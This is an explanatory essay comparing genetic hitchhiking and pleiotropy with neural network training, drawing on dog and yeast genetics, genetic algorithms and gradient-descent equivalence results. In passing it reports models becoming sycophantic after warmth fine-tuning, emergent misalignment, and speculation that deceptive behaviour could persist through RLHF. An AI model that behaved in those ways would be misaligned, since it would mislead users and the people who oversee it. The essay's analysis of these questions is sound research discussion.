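# Genetic hitchhiking and pleiotropy as models of neural network training

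## How selection changes a population and how training changes a network

When breeders select for one trait, other traits often change too. Population geneticists have two explanations for this, genetic hitchhiking and pleiotropy. Some writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems behave as their developers intend, have used both ideas to explain why training a neural network to do one thing also changes its other behavior.

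By selecting for distinctive spots, Dalmatian breeders probably also fixed in the breed a mutation that raises the uric acid in the dogs' urine and makes them prone to urinary stones. *Mutations in the SLC2A9 Gene Cause Hyperuricosuria and Hyperuricemia in the Dog* (Bannasch, Safra and colleagues, 2008) reports two copies of the mutation in each of the 247 Dalmatians tested and none in 378 dogs of 58 other breeds.

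In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five language models to sound warmer. The warm models gave wrong answers about 7 percentage points more often than the originals, and 11 points more often when the user stated a false belief along with the question.

Whether the resemblance goes any deeper depends on how each process works.

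### Selection in a population

An organism's genome is all of its DNA. A gene is a stretch of DNA that affects how the organism develops or functions, and an allele is one of the versions of a gene found in a population. A dog carries two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and the two may be the same allele or different ones. A trait is any measurable characteristic, such as spot size or the amount of uric acid in the urine. Some alleles, including the Dalmatian mutation, affect a trait only in animals that have two copies.

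A population is a group of organisms that breed among themselves. Pedigree dogs form unusually closed populations because a dog can enter a breed's register only if both its parents are in it (Farrell, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2015, *The challenges of pedigree dog health*). Inheritance is the passing of alleles from parents to offspring. A breeder who likes a dog's coat cannot pass on the coat alone, because each puppy inherits half of the dog's genome. Farrell and colleagues warn that if a champion sire carries a disease gene, the gene can quickly spread across the whole breed.

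Fitness, in the technical sense, is reproductive success. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that applies evolutionary theory to AI, defines the fitness of a type of organism as its number in the next generation divided by its number in this one. If p is the type's present share of the population, w its fitness and w̄ the average fitness of the whole population, then its share in the next generation is

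p′ = p × w / w̄

Suppose a tenth of a colony of bacteria carries a certain allele, and carriers leave an average of 2.2 descendants each while the others leave 2.0. The average fitness is 2.02, so the carriers' share rises from 10 per cent to about 10.9 per cent in one generation. In this calculation, the make-up of the colony shifts because some bacteria leave more copies than others, without any individual bacterium changing.

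Chance also affects the result, because real organisms leave more or fewer descendants than their expected average. The same essay gives the rule of thumb that a fitness advantage s has a reliable effect only if s multiplied by the effective population size is at least 1. In a population of 100, an advantage of half a per cent is therefore too small to have a reliable effect, and an allele can become common or vanish by chance, which geneticists call drift.

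Sexual reproduction adds recombination, the reshuffling of parental DNA. When a dog produces sperm or eggs, the two chromosomes of each pair exchange segments, so a puppy can inherit a combination of alleles that neither chromosome held before. Recombination often separates alleles that lie far apart on a chromosome but rarely separates close neighbours.

The uric-acid mutation seems to have a neighbour of this kind. Bannasch and colleagues report that it lies close to a gene that modifies the size of the spots. *R-locus for roaned coat is associated with a tandem duplication* places the DNA marker that best separates Dalmatians from roan-coated dogs about 2.9 million DNA letters from the mutation. Two neighbouring sites can still be inherited separately. Breeders crossed a Dalmatian with a Pointer and mated the descendants back to Dalmatians, which brought the normal version of the uric-acid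 gene into the breed and kept the Dalmatian's looks.

### Training a network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The parameters determine the network's output for each input. The smallest model in the warmth experiment has 8 billion parameters. The architecture, or layout of the calculation, normally stays fixed during training.

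Training needs a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient is the list that says, for every parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter were changed slightly. A training step uses this list to move all the parameters at once, each by a small amount, in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ′ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ (theta) is the list of parameters before the step, θ′ is the list after it, ∇L(θ) is the gradient of the loss L, and η (eta) is the learning rate, a small positive number that sets the size of the step. This procedure is called gradient descent.

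A training step that changes a network's output for one input can also change its outputs for others, as a network with a single parameter shows. The network multiplies its input by θ, which starts at 1. The only training example has the input 1 and the correct output 2, and the loss is the squared error. The gradient is then 2 × (1 − 2) × 1 = −2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.1 moves θ from 1 to 1.2. This changes the output for the training input from 1 to 1.2, as intended, but it also changes the output for an input of 3, which was not in the training data, from 3 to 3.6. Large networks have far more ways to change one output without changing another, but nothing guarantees that a training step will do so.

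In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a batch, a small sample of the training examples. One complete pass through the training examples is called an epoch.

Developers train language models in stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, developers train the pre-trained model further on a smaller, more specific set of examples. For instance, Ibrahim and colleagues took real conversations between people and language models, had each model reply rewritten in a warmer style with the same intended content, and trained on the results for two epochs.

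In reinforcement learning, the network learns from scores instead of example answers. It produces a response, and a scoring program, or a second network trained on human judgements, gives it a score called the reward. The training step then makes high-scoring responses more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. One reward often covers a response of several hundred words, so the step can also raise the probability of phrases that didn't contribute to the high score.

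The warm models' extra errors are a collateral change, meaning a change in behaviour that the training did not target. General damage from fine-tuning is a poor explanation for them. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, terse style, and their accuracy stayed close to the originals' or improved. The researchers acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth, but something in the warm style led to the extra errors. Other fine-tuning experiments have produced much wider collateral changes, such as emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

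### What the two words would require

In hitchhiking, an allele spreads because offspring inherit it together with a favoured allele, not because of its own effect. In pleiotropy, one gene influences two or more traits.

Hitchhiking and pleiotropy can both produce what geneticists call a correlated response, a change in one trait caused by selection on another, so the response alone does not show which one caused it. In a Soviet experiment that began in the 1950s, Dmitri Belyaev's team bred foxes for tameness only, and *The domestication of the larynx* recounts that white spots, floppy ears and curly tails appeared within six generations. One possible explanation is pleiotropy, in which the genes for tameness also shape ears and coats. *The neural crest cell hypothesis*, a critique of that line of explanation, accepts that such experiments reveal genuine correlated responses but denies that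 they imply pleiotropy. Similarly, the fact that warmth and error rose together in the warm models does not explain why they did.

For hitchhiking to apply literally, a training run would have to contain rival versions of at least two separable parts of a network. Some process would have to copy these versions in unequal numbers, and one version would have to become more common only because it was copied along with a successful version of another part. There would also have to be a way to separate the two, as the Pointer cross separated the spots from the uric acid. Otherwise no one could test whether the first version spread only because it was copied with the second.

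Pleiotropy has a less demanding condition than hitchhiking. A gene can affect two traits in a single animal, regardless of the rest of the population, so a literal counterpart needs only a unit inside the network that someone can alter by itself and that affects two or more behaviours. This condition may be too easy to meet. Most parameters of a language model help compute most of its outputs, and if every parameter counts as pleiotropic, pleiotropy can't explain why making a model warmer would cause errors but barely affect its mathematics. To be useful, the claim has to identify a unit that changes some behaviours but not others when it is altered.

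Ibrahim and colleagues' hypothesis has elements of both hitchhiking and pleiotropy. They expected warm language to occur together with accommodating behaviour, such as avoiding contradiction, in the human writing from which models learn. This statistical association is similar to the one between neighbouring alleles in a breed. But fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, not the text. If the association survives in the finished model, it does so in those parameters, and some of the same parameters may produce both the warm language and the accommodating behaviour.

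### Three differences

A breeder compares many dogs alive at the same time and lets some of them reproduce. A training run has only one network, and each step replaces its list of parameters with a slightly different list. Because there is no population in which a type's share could rise or fall, the equation for p′ does not apply to training.

Nothing in the run is copied and inherited, either. After a step there is the same network with altered numbers, and no parent, no offspring and no recombination. (Developers do build new models from the weights or outputs of old ones. That is inheritance of a sort, but it happens between runs.)

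Finally, all of a network's behaviours depend on the same billions of parameters. A reply about grief and a reply about drug dosages each yield a gradient over all of them, so an update based on one reply can alter the other. A gene can also affect several traits, but a breeder can hope to replace the allele at one site and leave the rest of the genome nearly unchanged.

At first glance, training's lack of a population and of inheritance is a strong reason to doubt hitchhiking as a model, while the sharing of parameters makes something like pleiotropy more plausible.

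### Who has made the comparison

Some comparisons between AI and evolution place the evolving population outside the training run. Kaznatcheev and Kording (2022), in *Nothing makes sense in deep learning, except in the light of evolution*, look for evolution in the research field, where published algorithms vary, later papers adopt traits from earlier ones, and some traits die out. They call training a single network's weights "development", the counterpart of an embryo growing into an animal. *The Selfish Machine* examines an argument by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks that competition among companies will subject AI systems to natural selection, because the systems will vary, differ in success and pass on their characteristics.

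Other writers compare the training run itself with selection. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares liken gradient descent to natural selection to argue that training will not produce the goals that developers want. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues in response that breeding is the closer match, since developers choose the training text and the rewards much as breeders choose the conditions in which dogs succeed. The post concedes that breeders must wait for useful variation to appear, while gradient descent adjusts every weight on every example.

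*Selection for selectability* compares evolution and training term by term. Development turns a genome into an organism that the environment scores, just as the architecture turns parameters into behaviour that the loss scores. The paper cautions that "shared form is not shared dynamics". *Gradient descent is not just more efficient genetic algorithms* goes further, describing a case in which gradient descent behaves completely differently from a program that mutates candidates and keeps the best ones.

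An early forum comment used the term "hitchhiking" to describe how deceptive behaviour might persist in a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback. It suggested a comparison with harmful recessive alleles, which survive in a population by hitchhiking with a beneficial partner. Its example, the sickle-cell allele, fits hitchhiking only loosely, because the benefit and the harm come from the same allele rather than from neighbouring ones. One copy protects against malaria, and two copies cause disease.

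The commenter almost immediately doubted the comparison because of the unit of selection, meaning whatever selection keeps or discards as a whole. Offspring inherit DNA in blocks, which is why hitchhiking is so common in evolution. Parameters are not bound together in this way, and the commenter guessed that any groups of them that training did update together would be rare and short-lived.

In one respect, training works in larger blocks than inheritance does, because every step can change every parameter. But a gradient also gives a separate number for each parameter, whereas a breeder's choice between two dogs does not evaluate each gene separately. Under plain gradient descent, a parameter that has no influence on the loss gets a gradient of zero and stays where it is, even if changing its neighbours reduces the loss. A harmless or mildly harmful allele next to a favoured one tends to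 be inherited with it until recombination separates them.

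## Genetic hitchhiking and what it requires

Maynard Smith and Haigh named hitchhiking in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (1974). They asked what happens to the alleles near a favourable mutation as it spreads, and calculated how much recombination is needed to stop those alleles from spreading too. The effect is easiest to follow without recombination.

### A sweep without recombination

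In a hypothetical population of 1,000 bacteria, each with a single copy of its genome, 300 carry allele b at one site and 700 carry an alternative. Neither allele affects fitness. A mutation, M, that raises fitness by 10 per cent then arises at another site in one of the 300 genomes with b.

Bacteria that divide without exchanging DNA pass on the whole genome, so every descendant of the mutant has both M and b. If M spreads, the ratio of bacteria with M to those without it grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. The ratio starts at 1 to 999, is about even after 72 generations and reaches 999 to 1 after about 145. When every genome has M, the share with b has also risen, from 30 to 100 per cent, even though b gave the bacteria no advantage. If M had arisen in one of the 700 genomes without b, b would have disappeared.

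Geneticists call this kind of takeover a selective sweep. Most favourable mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare. When Maynard Smith and Haigh simulated populations of 200, a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage died out in 352 of 424 runs.

A hitchhiker can be harmful. Suppose b lowers fitness by 2 per cent. A genome with both M and b has a fitness of 1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078, compared with 1.00 for a genome with neither. At first b becomes rarer, because nearly all its carriers lack M. Its share drops to about 18 per cent around generation 46. But the few genomes with both keep multiplying, and b passes 70 per cent by generation 100 and 99 per cent by generation 150. Genomes with both would be fitter than genomes with neither as long as b lowered fitness by less than about 9 per cent. Once b is in every genome, selection can't remove it unless a new mutation produces an alternative.

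Harmful hitchhikers can also spread in species that recombine. *Evidence for Hitchhiking of Deleterious Mutations within the Human Genome* reports simulations in which a sweep reduced the total number of harmful variants near the favoured site but, at intermediate rates of recombination, increased the number that were common in the population.

### How recombination limits the effect

Geneticists use the term linkage disequilibrium for a statistical association in a population between alleles at different sites. One measure of it compares how often two alleles occur in the same genome with how often they would do so by chance:

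D = share with both M and b − (share with M × share with b)

When M first appears in the example, D is 0.001 − (0.001 × 0.3) = 0.0007. If D were zero, knowing that a genome had M would give no information about whether it had b. In a population of one genome, D is zero whatever alleles the genome contains.

Maynard Smith and Haigh's basic model has organisms with one copy of each gene that mate at random. The recombination fraction, c, is the probability that an offspring gets its allele at one site from one parent and its allele at the other site from the other parent. At the start, no genome with M has the alternative to b, while 70 per cent of the other genomes do. Recombination shrinks this gap by a factor of (1 − c) in each generation. Meanwhile M is spreading at a rate that depends on its advantage, s. If c is much smaller than s, the result is approximately

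final share of the alternative ÷ its initial share ≈ (c / s) × ln(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the share of M at the start and ln is the natural logarithm. A small result means strong hitchhiking, since b has replaced nearly all the copies of its alternative. The formula is roughly a count of M's opportunities to escape from b. M needs about ln(1/p₀)/s generations to become common, and c is the chance of separation in each of them. Doubling the recombination fraction therefore has the same effect as halving the advantage.

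With an advantage of 10 per cent and 1,000 genomes, the model gives these results for an allele that starts at 30 per cent:

| Recombination fraction | Final share of b |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 0.0001 | 99.5% |
| 0.001 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 65% |
| 0.5 (different chromosomes) | 30% |

For a recombination fraction of 0.01, the short formula predicts that the alternative keeps 69 per cent of its original share, but the full calculation gives about half. Maynard Smith and Haigh warn that the approximation is good only when the result is below about a tenth.

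Hitchhiking also affects a much smaller region if an animal needs two copies of M to benefit. Suppose M starts at one in a million in animals with two copies of each gene, and has an advantage of 10 per cent. If a single copy helps, M cuts the alternative to a tenth of its initial share at sites with a recombination fraction of up to 0.00036. That limit falls to about 0.00000001 if M helps only animals with two copies. Almost no animal has two copies while M is rare, so M spreads very slowly and recombination has far more time to separate it from its neighbours.

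### Four requirements

The bacterial example depends on coexisting variants, inheritance in blocks, differential reproduction and limited recombination. Removing any one of them stops the hitchhiking.

Hitchhiking requires a population with different variants. If all 1,000 bacteria have b from the beginning, its share can't rise, however far M spreads. The same is true if there is only one bacterium. The variants must also be unevenly distributed between genomes with M and genomes without it. If 30 per cent of the population had b, and M arose in ten bacteria at once, three of them with b, the sweep would leave b's share at about 30 per cent.

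Without differential reproduction, M has no advantage that would spread it through the population. Chance may still make b more or less common, but its expected share stays at 30 per cent.

Because M and b are inherited as a block, whatever copies M also copies b. If they were separate molecules that copied themselves independently, and the 10 per cent advantage applied only to M, M could reach every cell while b stayed at 30 per cent.

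Even where offspring inherit large blocks, recombination can prevent hitchhiking if it breaks the blocks up faster than M spreads. For sites on different chromosomes, c is 0.5 and the gap halves every generation. After ten generations, M is in only about 3 genomes in 1,000, but less than a thousandth of the gap remains. Maynard Smith and Haigh's simulations show the same effect at shorter distances. With a recombination fraction of 0.01, a mutation with a 10 per cent advantage took over in 17 runs, and in 7 of them it eliminated the neighbouring allele that it had not started with. With a fraction of 0.05, it took over in 13 runs and never eliminated that allele.

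### Hitchhiking in yeast

When yeast reproduces without sex, its whole genome is inherited as one block. According to *How does adaptation sweep through the genome?*, microbes usually reproduce this way in evolution experiments. Biologists once expected such populations to evolve by one complete sweep after another.

Lang, Rice and colleagues (2013), in *Pervasive Genetic Hitchhiking and Clonal Interference in 40 Evolving Yeast Populations*, studied 40 populations that had grown in a rich medium for 1,000 generations. Fourteen had about a million cells and 26 had about 100,000, and the cells had one copy of each gene. The researchers sequenced DNA from each whole culture at 12 points in time, roughly 80 generations apart, so they could follow any mutation that reached about a tenth of the population. They found 1,020 mutations, 253 of which spread to the entire population.

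The mutations often rose in groups, which Lang and colleagues call cohorts. The members of a cohort had unrelated functions but became common at the same time and rate. Several cohorts often competed in one population, so a beneficial mutation could reach a substantial share and still die out because a fitter cohort replaced its carriers.

To find the mutations that were driving these changes, the team looked for genes that had mutated repeatedly. Across the 40 populations, 24 genes had three or more mutations, compared with about two expected by chance. Protein-changing mutations in those genes took over in 37 per cent of cases. Synonymous mutations, which leave the protein unchanged and probably have little effect on fitness, took over in 24 per cent, about the same as the 23 per cent for protein-changing mutations in genes that mutated only once. A mutation's chance of taking over depended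 on how fast it was spreading when it first became detectable, which reflects the rest of the genome as well as the mutation itself. For a given initial rate, neutral mutations were as likely to take over as beneficial ones.

A cohort can contain several beneficial mutations, so rising together does not prove that a mutation is a hitchhiker. Lang and colleagues therefore tested the mutations in one population separately. By generation 545, mutations in the genes ELO1 and GAS1 had taken over and one in STE12 was about to, and the cells were on average 4.3 per cent fitter than their ancestor. They mated evolved cells with the ancestor, which restored the missing recombination, and measured the fitness of 80 offspring with different combinations of the three mutations. The GAS1 and STE12 mutations each increased fitness, but the ELO1 mutation had no effect, so it had spread only because it was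 in the same genome as the others.

This is the best kind of evidence for hitchhiking because it tests each allele separately. The result also fits the team's wider data, in which GAS1 had mutated in three of the 40 populations, STE12 in nine, and ELO1 only in this one.

### Hitchhiking in a computer program

None of the four requirements involves DNA. A genetic algorithm is a program that solves problems by imitating evolution. It keeps a population of candidate solutions, usually strings of 0s and 1s, and scores them. It then copies the high scorers more often, exchanges segments between copies and makes occasional random changes.

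In *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, Mitchell, Forrest and Holland proposed a family of test problems to study what makes genetic algorithms succeed. In the simplest, each candidate is a string of 64 digits divided into eight blocks of eight. A block adds 8 points if all its digits are 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best score is 64. The problem looks ideal for a genetic algorithm, which should be able to find different blocks in different strings and then combine them.

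Mitchell and Forrest, in *Fitness Landscapes*, report that the algorithm was slow in practice, needing about 60,000 evaluations on average, and they attribute at least part of the delay to hitchhiking. When a string completed a block, its copies filled the population because it scored highly, and they carried any 0s from the rest of the string with them. These 0s displaced 1s that other strings had already found. The delay was worst for blocks close to the completed one, as the model of linked alleles predicts, because a random cut rarely separates close neighbours.

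A much simpler program took only about 6,000 evaluations. It keeps a single string, changes one digit at random, and accepts the change unless the score falls. A 0 can survive in this string for a long time, but it can't hitchhike, because there are no other strings in which it could replace a 1.

The tenfold difference in speed is not a reliable measure of the damage from hitchhiking. Two other programs that also kept a single string, but accepted only changes that raised the score, never found the solution within 256,000 evaluations. Howard and Sheppard (2004) note in *The Royal Road Not Taken* that researchers have offered several explanations for the genetic algorithm's poor results. Still, the 0s did spread in a program with no chemistry, so hitchhiking does not need DNA. It does need a population, because hitchhiking is by definition a rise in one variant's share at the expense of others.

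Mitchell and Forrest's remedies also follow from the requirements. They recommend a large population and enough random change to keep both digits available at every position, selection weak enough that one good block doesn't crowd out the rest, and frequent exchange of segments. *When will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing* (Mitchell, Holland and Forrest, 1993) analyses an idealised algorithm that draws a fresh random string each time. It saves the first string that has a completed block, and when a later string has a block that is still missing, it crosses the two so that the saved string gains the new block. The 0s elsewhere in the saved string do no harm, because the algorithm draws every new string independently of it. By Mitchell and Forrest's formulas, it should solve a problem of this size in about 680 evaluations, against about 5,400 for the successful single-string program.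 But the algorithm has to be given the target blocks in advance, which makes it useless for real problems.

### Drift and background selection

Random drift can also carry a useless allele to 100 per cent, so a rise in b does not by itself establish hitchhiking. Under drift, a rise in one generation does not make a rise in the next more likely, whereas a hitchhiking allele will probably keep rising while the favoured allele it is linked to spreads.

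Hitchhiking also has a random element. Selection spreads whichever alleles accompany M, but those alleles depend on the genome in which M happens to arise. In the bacterial example, M had a 30 per cent chance of arising in a genome with b and a 70 per cent chance of arising in one without it, so b's expected final share is still 30 per cent. Geneticists call the random changes that build up over many sweeps genetic draft.

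Population size affects drift much more than hitchhiking. Drift takes about as many generations to halve a population's neutral variation as the population has members. On one set of assumptions, with a 10 per cent selective advantage, Maynard Smith and Haigh estimate that hitchhiking takes 2,110 generations to do the same in a population of 100 and 15,800 in a population of a million. Drift would therefore dominate in the small population and hitchhiking in the large one. Ohta and Kimura disputed this in 1975. Maynard Smith and Haigh replied in *The hitch-hiking effect*, defending their method but accepting that their conclusion depends on how much selection is going on, which was their least certain assumption.

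Background selection is the loss of neutral alleles that are near harmful ones. If a very harmful mutation arises in a genome with b, that genome's descendants die out, and their copies of b are lost. Repeated many times, this lowers the variety of neutral alleles in a region, as a sweep does, but it requires no favourable mutation.

Hitchhiking and background selection are hard to tell apart from DNA surveys. According to *The classical hitchhiking model with continuous mutational pressure and purifying selection*, geneticists in the late 1980s found unusually little variation in parts of the fruit fly genome where recombination is rare. Hitchhiking would explain the pattern, but background selection also has its strongest effect where recombination is rare, according to *Background Selection as Baseline for Nucleotide Variation across the Genome*.

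### Selection of a trait and selection for it

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced a distinction between selection *for* a trait and selection *of* a trait that helps describe all such cases. *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (Sober, 2008) says there is selection for a trait if having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better, and selection of a trait if the individuals that have it are fitter on average, whatever the reason. In the bacterial example, there is selection for M and, once M has spread far enough, selection of b, even if b itself reduces fitness.

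*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes a toy that Sober used to illustrate the distinction between "selection for" and "selection of". The toy has four levels, with holes that get smaller from top to bottom, and contains balls of several sizes and colours. The smallest balls all happen to be green. When someone shakes the toy, only the green balls reach the bottom. They get there because they are small, so there is selection for smallness and selection of greenness.

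The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini objected that if two traits always occur together, natural selection cannot favour one and not the other. For example, hearts always make a thumping noise when they pump blood. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, replies that selection for a trait is a matter of cause and effect, which experiments can investigate even when the traits never separate in nature. A biologist could muffle the noise of a heart that still pumped, or disable one of two linked genes and then the other. The yeast cross did much the same for ELO1. Sober seems right, because two traits that always occur together need not be equally responsible for the result, even though observation is limited in what it can reveal about them.

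Conversely, a trait can be selected for or against even when individuals with it do no better or worse on average than those without it. Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, describes an experiment by Candolin on the water boatman, an aquatic insect whose males compete for mates. Large males mated more often, but large foreleg segments made a male less successful. Because large males also tended to have large segments, the two effects cancelled out. Males with large segments therefore did about as well on average as males with small ones, even though there was selection against large segments.

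Hitchhiking and pleiotropy are two ways to get selection of a trait without selection for it. In pleiotropy, a gene can spread because it improves one trait, and spread a useless second trait with it. Sober's toy involves neither process. Luque objects that the balls never multiply, which is a serious omission for hitchhiking. A sieve can pick out the one bacterium in 1,000 that has M and b, but that bacterium must reproduce to become a population.

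## Whether gradient descent is a form of selection

Hitchhiking requires a population, and a training run has only one network. Even so, several mathematical results connect training with selection. They show that a procedure that makes small enough random changes to a network, and keeps the ones that help, moves the network along the gradient on average. But hitchhiking depends on what happens within a single run, where the random changes do not average out.

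### Mutation and acceptance in one network

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a procedure that starts with one neural network and never calculates a gradient. To every parameter it adds a random number drawn from a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ (sigma), then measures the loss again. It keeps the altered network if the loss has not risen, and otherwise goes back to the old one.

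For small mutations, the average change per attempt is

average change in θ = −(σ / √(2π)) × ∇L(θ) / |∇L(θ)|

where |∇L(θ)| is the length of the gradient. Dividing by the length leaves only the gradient's direction, so this is gradient descent with steps of a fixed size, about 0.4σ.

Each mutation has a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. A small mutation affects the loss only through the part along the gradient, so the procedure accepts the half of mutations that point downhill and rejects the rest. The part at right angles doesn't affect whether a mutation is accepted. It is as likely to point one way as the opposite way, so it averages to zero over many runs, but in any one run it stays in the network as noise.

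In a second version, a mutation that raises the loss by ΔL is accepted with probability e^(−βΔL), where the constant β (beta) sets how strict the procedure is. The average step is −(βσ²/2) × ∇L(θ), the same as a step of ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2.

Whitelam and colleagues tested the strict version on a network with 7,489 parameters that had to learn a sine curve. Individual runs of mutation and selection scattered around the path of gradient descent, and averaging 100 of them gave essentially the same network as gradient descent. Each run needed only one network and its latest mutant, not a population. The match is exact only for infinitely small mutations. With larger ones, the procedure can still learn, but it no longer follows gradient descent.

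### Many offspring and one survivor

Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extends the result to an algorithm in which a parent network has M mutated offspring in each generation. The best offspring replaces the parent unless the parent is better than all of them. On average this algorithm also follows the direction of the gradient, and its steps lengthen slowly as M grows. With 100 offspring the average step is about 2.5σ, roughly six times as long as with one, but each step requires 100 times as many measurements of the loss.

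Producing more offspring does not reduce the sideways noise. To a first approximation, selection doesn't depend on sideways changes, so they are as large in the selected mutant as in any other.

Over longer distances they do have a cost. The loss surface curves, so a sideways step usually raises the loss a little. The Hessian, a table of the second derivatives of the loss, describes this curvature, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along the surface's main directions. For an algorithm with one offspring, Whitelam estimates how much slower it is than gradient descent:

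slowdown ≈ 2π × (sum of all the curvatures ÷ the largest curvature)

The ratio in brackets is the effective rank, roughly the number of directions in which the surface is strongly curved. If a network had a million parameters and the loss curved equally in every direction, the slowdown would be about 6 million. In trained networks, the loss curves sharply in a few directions and is nearly flat in most. Whitelam cites measurements in which the k-th largest curvature is roughly proportional to 1/k^a, with a between 0.8 and 1.3. For a million parameters, the formula gives a slowdown of about 470 when a is 0.8 and 24 when a is 1.3. Whitelam presents this as a scaling argument, not a proof, because it assumes a fixed surface that curves upwards in every direction, which real networks may not have.

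The sideways changes are the closest thing to hitchhikers in this algorithm, and the slowdown measures the harm they do to the loss. A small slowdown means that most of them lie in directions that barely affect the loss, not that there are few of them.

### Results for populations

*Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) starts from a model in population genetics. (SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of training on small batches.) The model assumes that selection is strong and that mutations are so rare that each one takes over or dies out before the next arises. The evolving yeast populations did not meet the second assumption, since several groups of mutations often became more common at the same time.

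Kucharavy and colleagues derive an algorithm that tries random changes of limited size and keeps the best one. They prove that the best change approaches the gradient step as the number of tries grows without limit and the size of the changes shrinks, provided that the loss is smooth and the gradient isn't zero. The part of the change perpendicular to the gradient vanishes in this limit, because a step of limited length lowers the loss most when it points directly against the gradient.

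No real algorithm gets near the limit. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that a random change has no realistic chance of landing within 30 degrees of the gradient once a network has more than about 100 parameters. Yet with only 20 random changes tried per step, a network with 9,854 parameters passed 60 per cent accuracy at recognising handwritten digits after 800 steps. They suggest that many directions are good enough, since even the gradients from different batches point in different directions. With batches of four images, two gradient steps from the same network were most often about 80 degrees apart. If that is right, the algorithm worked without coming close to the gradient, and the theorem does not explain its success.

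Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, objects that Whitelam and colleagues took their acceptance rule from particle physics, so biologists can learn nothing about evolution from their result. Grimmer instead derives stochastic gradient descent from an asexual population. The parameters represent the average genome of one lineage within the population, and the amount of variation in that lineage sets the learning rate. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) reaches a similar result for a population whose genomes follow a bell curve. The average genome takes gradient steps, and the spread of the curve corresponds to genetic variance.

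Ordinary training doesn't meet Grimmer's conditions for simulating evolution faithfully, which require developers to add random noise of a prescribed size. When the variation in a lineage stays constant, every parameter must receive noise as large as the changes new mutations would cause, including parameters that have no effect on fitness. Ordinary training also has no rival lineages. Grimmer recovers the whole population by tracking many lineages and giving the fitter ones more weight. Because the modeled organisms don't recombine, a successful lineage spreads its entire genome. Hitchhiking would occur during this weighting of lineages, which is not part of a single training run.

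### The dispute over equivalence

In discussions of AI risk, the best-known version of the claim that gradient descent is a form of selection comes from Oliver Sourbut. *Genes did misalignment first*, an essay comparing evolution with AI training, relies on his argument. According to the essay, he gives conditions under which the two processes produce the same outputs from the same inputs.

In Sourbut's basic model, a parent divides into an exact copy and a mutant, and one of them becomes the next parent. The fitter the mutant, the better its chances. He assumes that fitness is a fixed function of the genome, that the genome is a list of continuous numbers, that mutations are infinitely small and equally likely in every direction, and that there is no recombination. Under these assumptions, the average successful mutation points exactly along the gradient of fitness. Sourbut concludes that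 natural selection, simplified in this way, is a form of stochastic gradient descent, and he sketches a version with a larger population and recombination.

A critic replied that the noise in Sourbut's model is unlike the noise in stochastic gradient descent, which arises because each batch is a small sample of the training data. Suppose two parameters each have an average gradient of zero, but every example that pushes one up also pushes the other up. Training will then move them up and down together. In Sourbut's model they move independently, because mutations have no preferred direction and selection does not favour any combination of the two.

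The critic also objected that plain gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate that doesn't depend on it, whereas in Sourbut's model the relation between steepness and step size depends on the selection rule. Besides, the two were bound to agree in direction, because if mutations are equally likely in every direction, only the gradient can give the average step a direction. If that agreement were enough, almost any method that tests small changes would be equivalent to gradient descent.

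Sourbut answered that many practical training methods also alter the step size, and that a more realistic model of selection would also produce correlated changes. He accepted that he had not shown that the noise was the same, but considered this a minor detail. In a later review of his argument, he said that all his models were far from real natural selection, and that he expected specific evidence about networks to easily outweigh the analogy.

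The critic is right that "equivalent" is too strong a word for two processes that agree only on average. Sourbut could still be right, for some purposes, that the noise is unimportant, but it matters for hitchhiking. A passenger's random changes average out to zero, so a theorem about averages would hold equally well whether or not a process has passengers.

### A parameter that does not affect the loss

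Suppose a network has two parameters, a and b. The loss falls by 1 whenever a rises by 1, and it does not depend on b. The gradient for b is zero, so gradient descent raises a and leaves b unchanged.

A mutate-and-select procedure changes both parameters at once, by random amounts with a standard deviation of 0.01. If a has increased, it keeps the mutant, including the change in b. After 400 accepted mutations, a has risen by about 3.2. The changes in b have partly cancelled out, and their total has a standard deviation of 0.01 × √400 = 0.2. In about two-thirds of runs, b ends within 0.2 of its starting value, and it is as likely to have fallen as risen.

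This is a minimal form of hitchhiking. Two networks exist briefly, the parent and the mutant, each with its own version of b. The mutant then replaces the parent because of the change in a, which leaves the mutant's version of b as the only one.

But it differs from the sweep in bacteria, in which allele b stayed with the same favourable mutation throughout. Here every mutant has a new random change in b, unrelated to the last one, so hitchhiking still changes b but produces no trend in any direction.

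Smaller mutations reduce the noise. If their size is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, a needs about 40,000 accepted mutations to rise by 3.2, and b typically moves 0.02. Making the mutations 100 times smaller makes the hitchhiking ten times smaller, and it disappears as mutation size approaches zero. The exception is the version that sometimes accepts harmful mutations, where the number of steps needed grows so quickly as the mutations shrink that b moves just as far.

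### Credit for the genome and credit for the parameter

These differences come from credit assignment, the way a procedure divides a score among the parts that produced it. Selection scores a whole genome at once, while a gradient scores each parameter separately.

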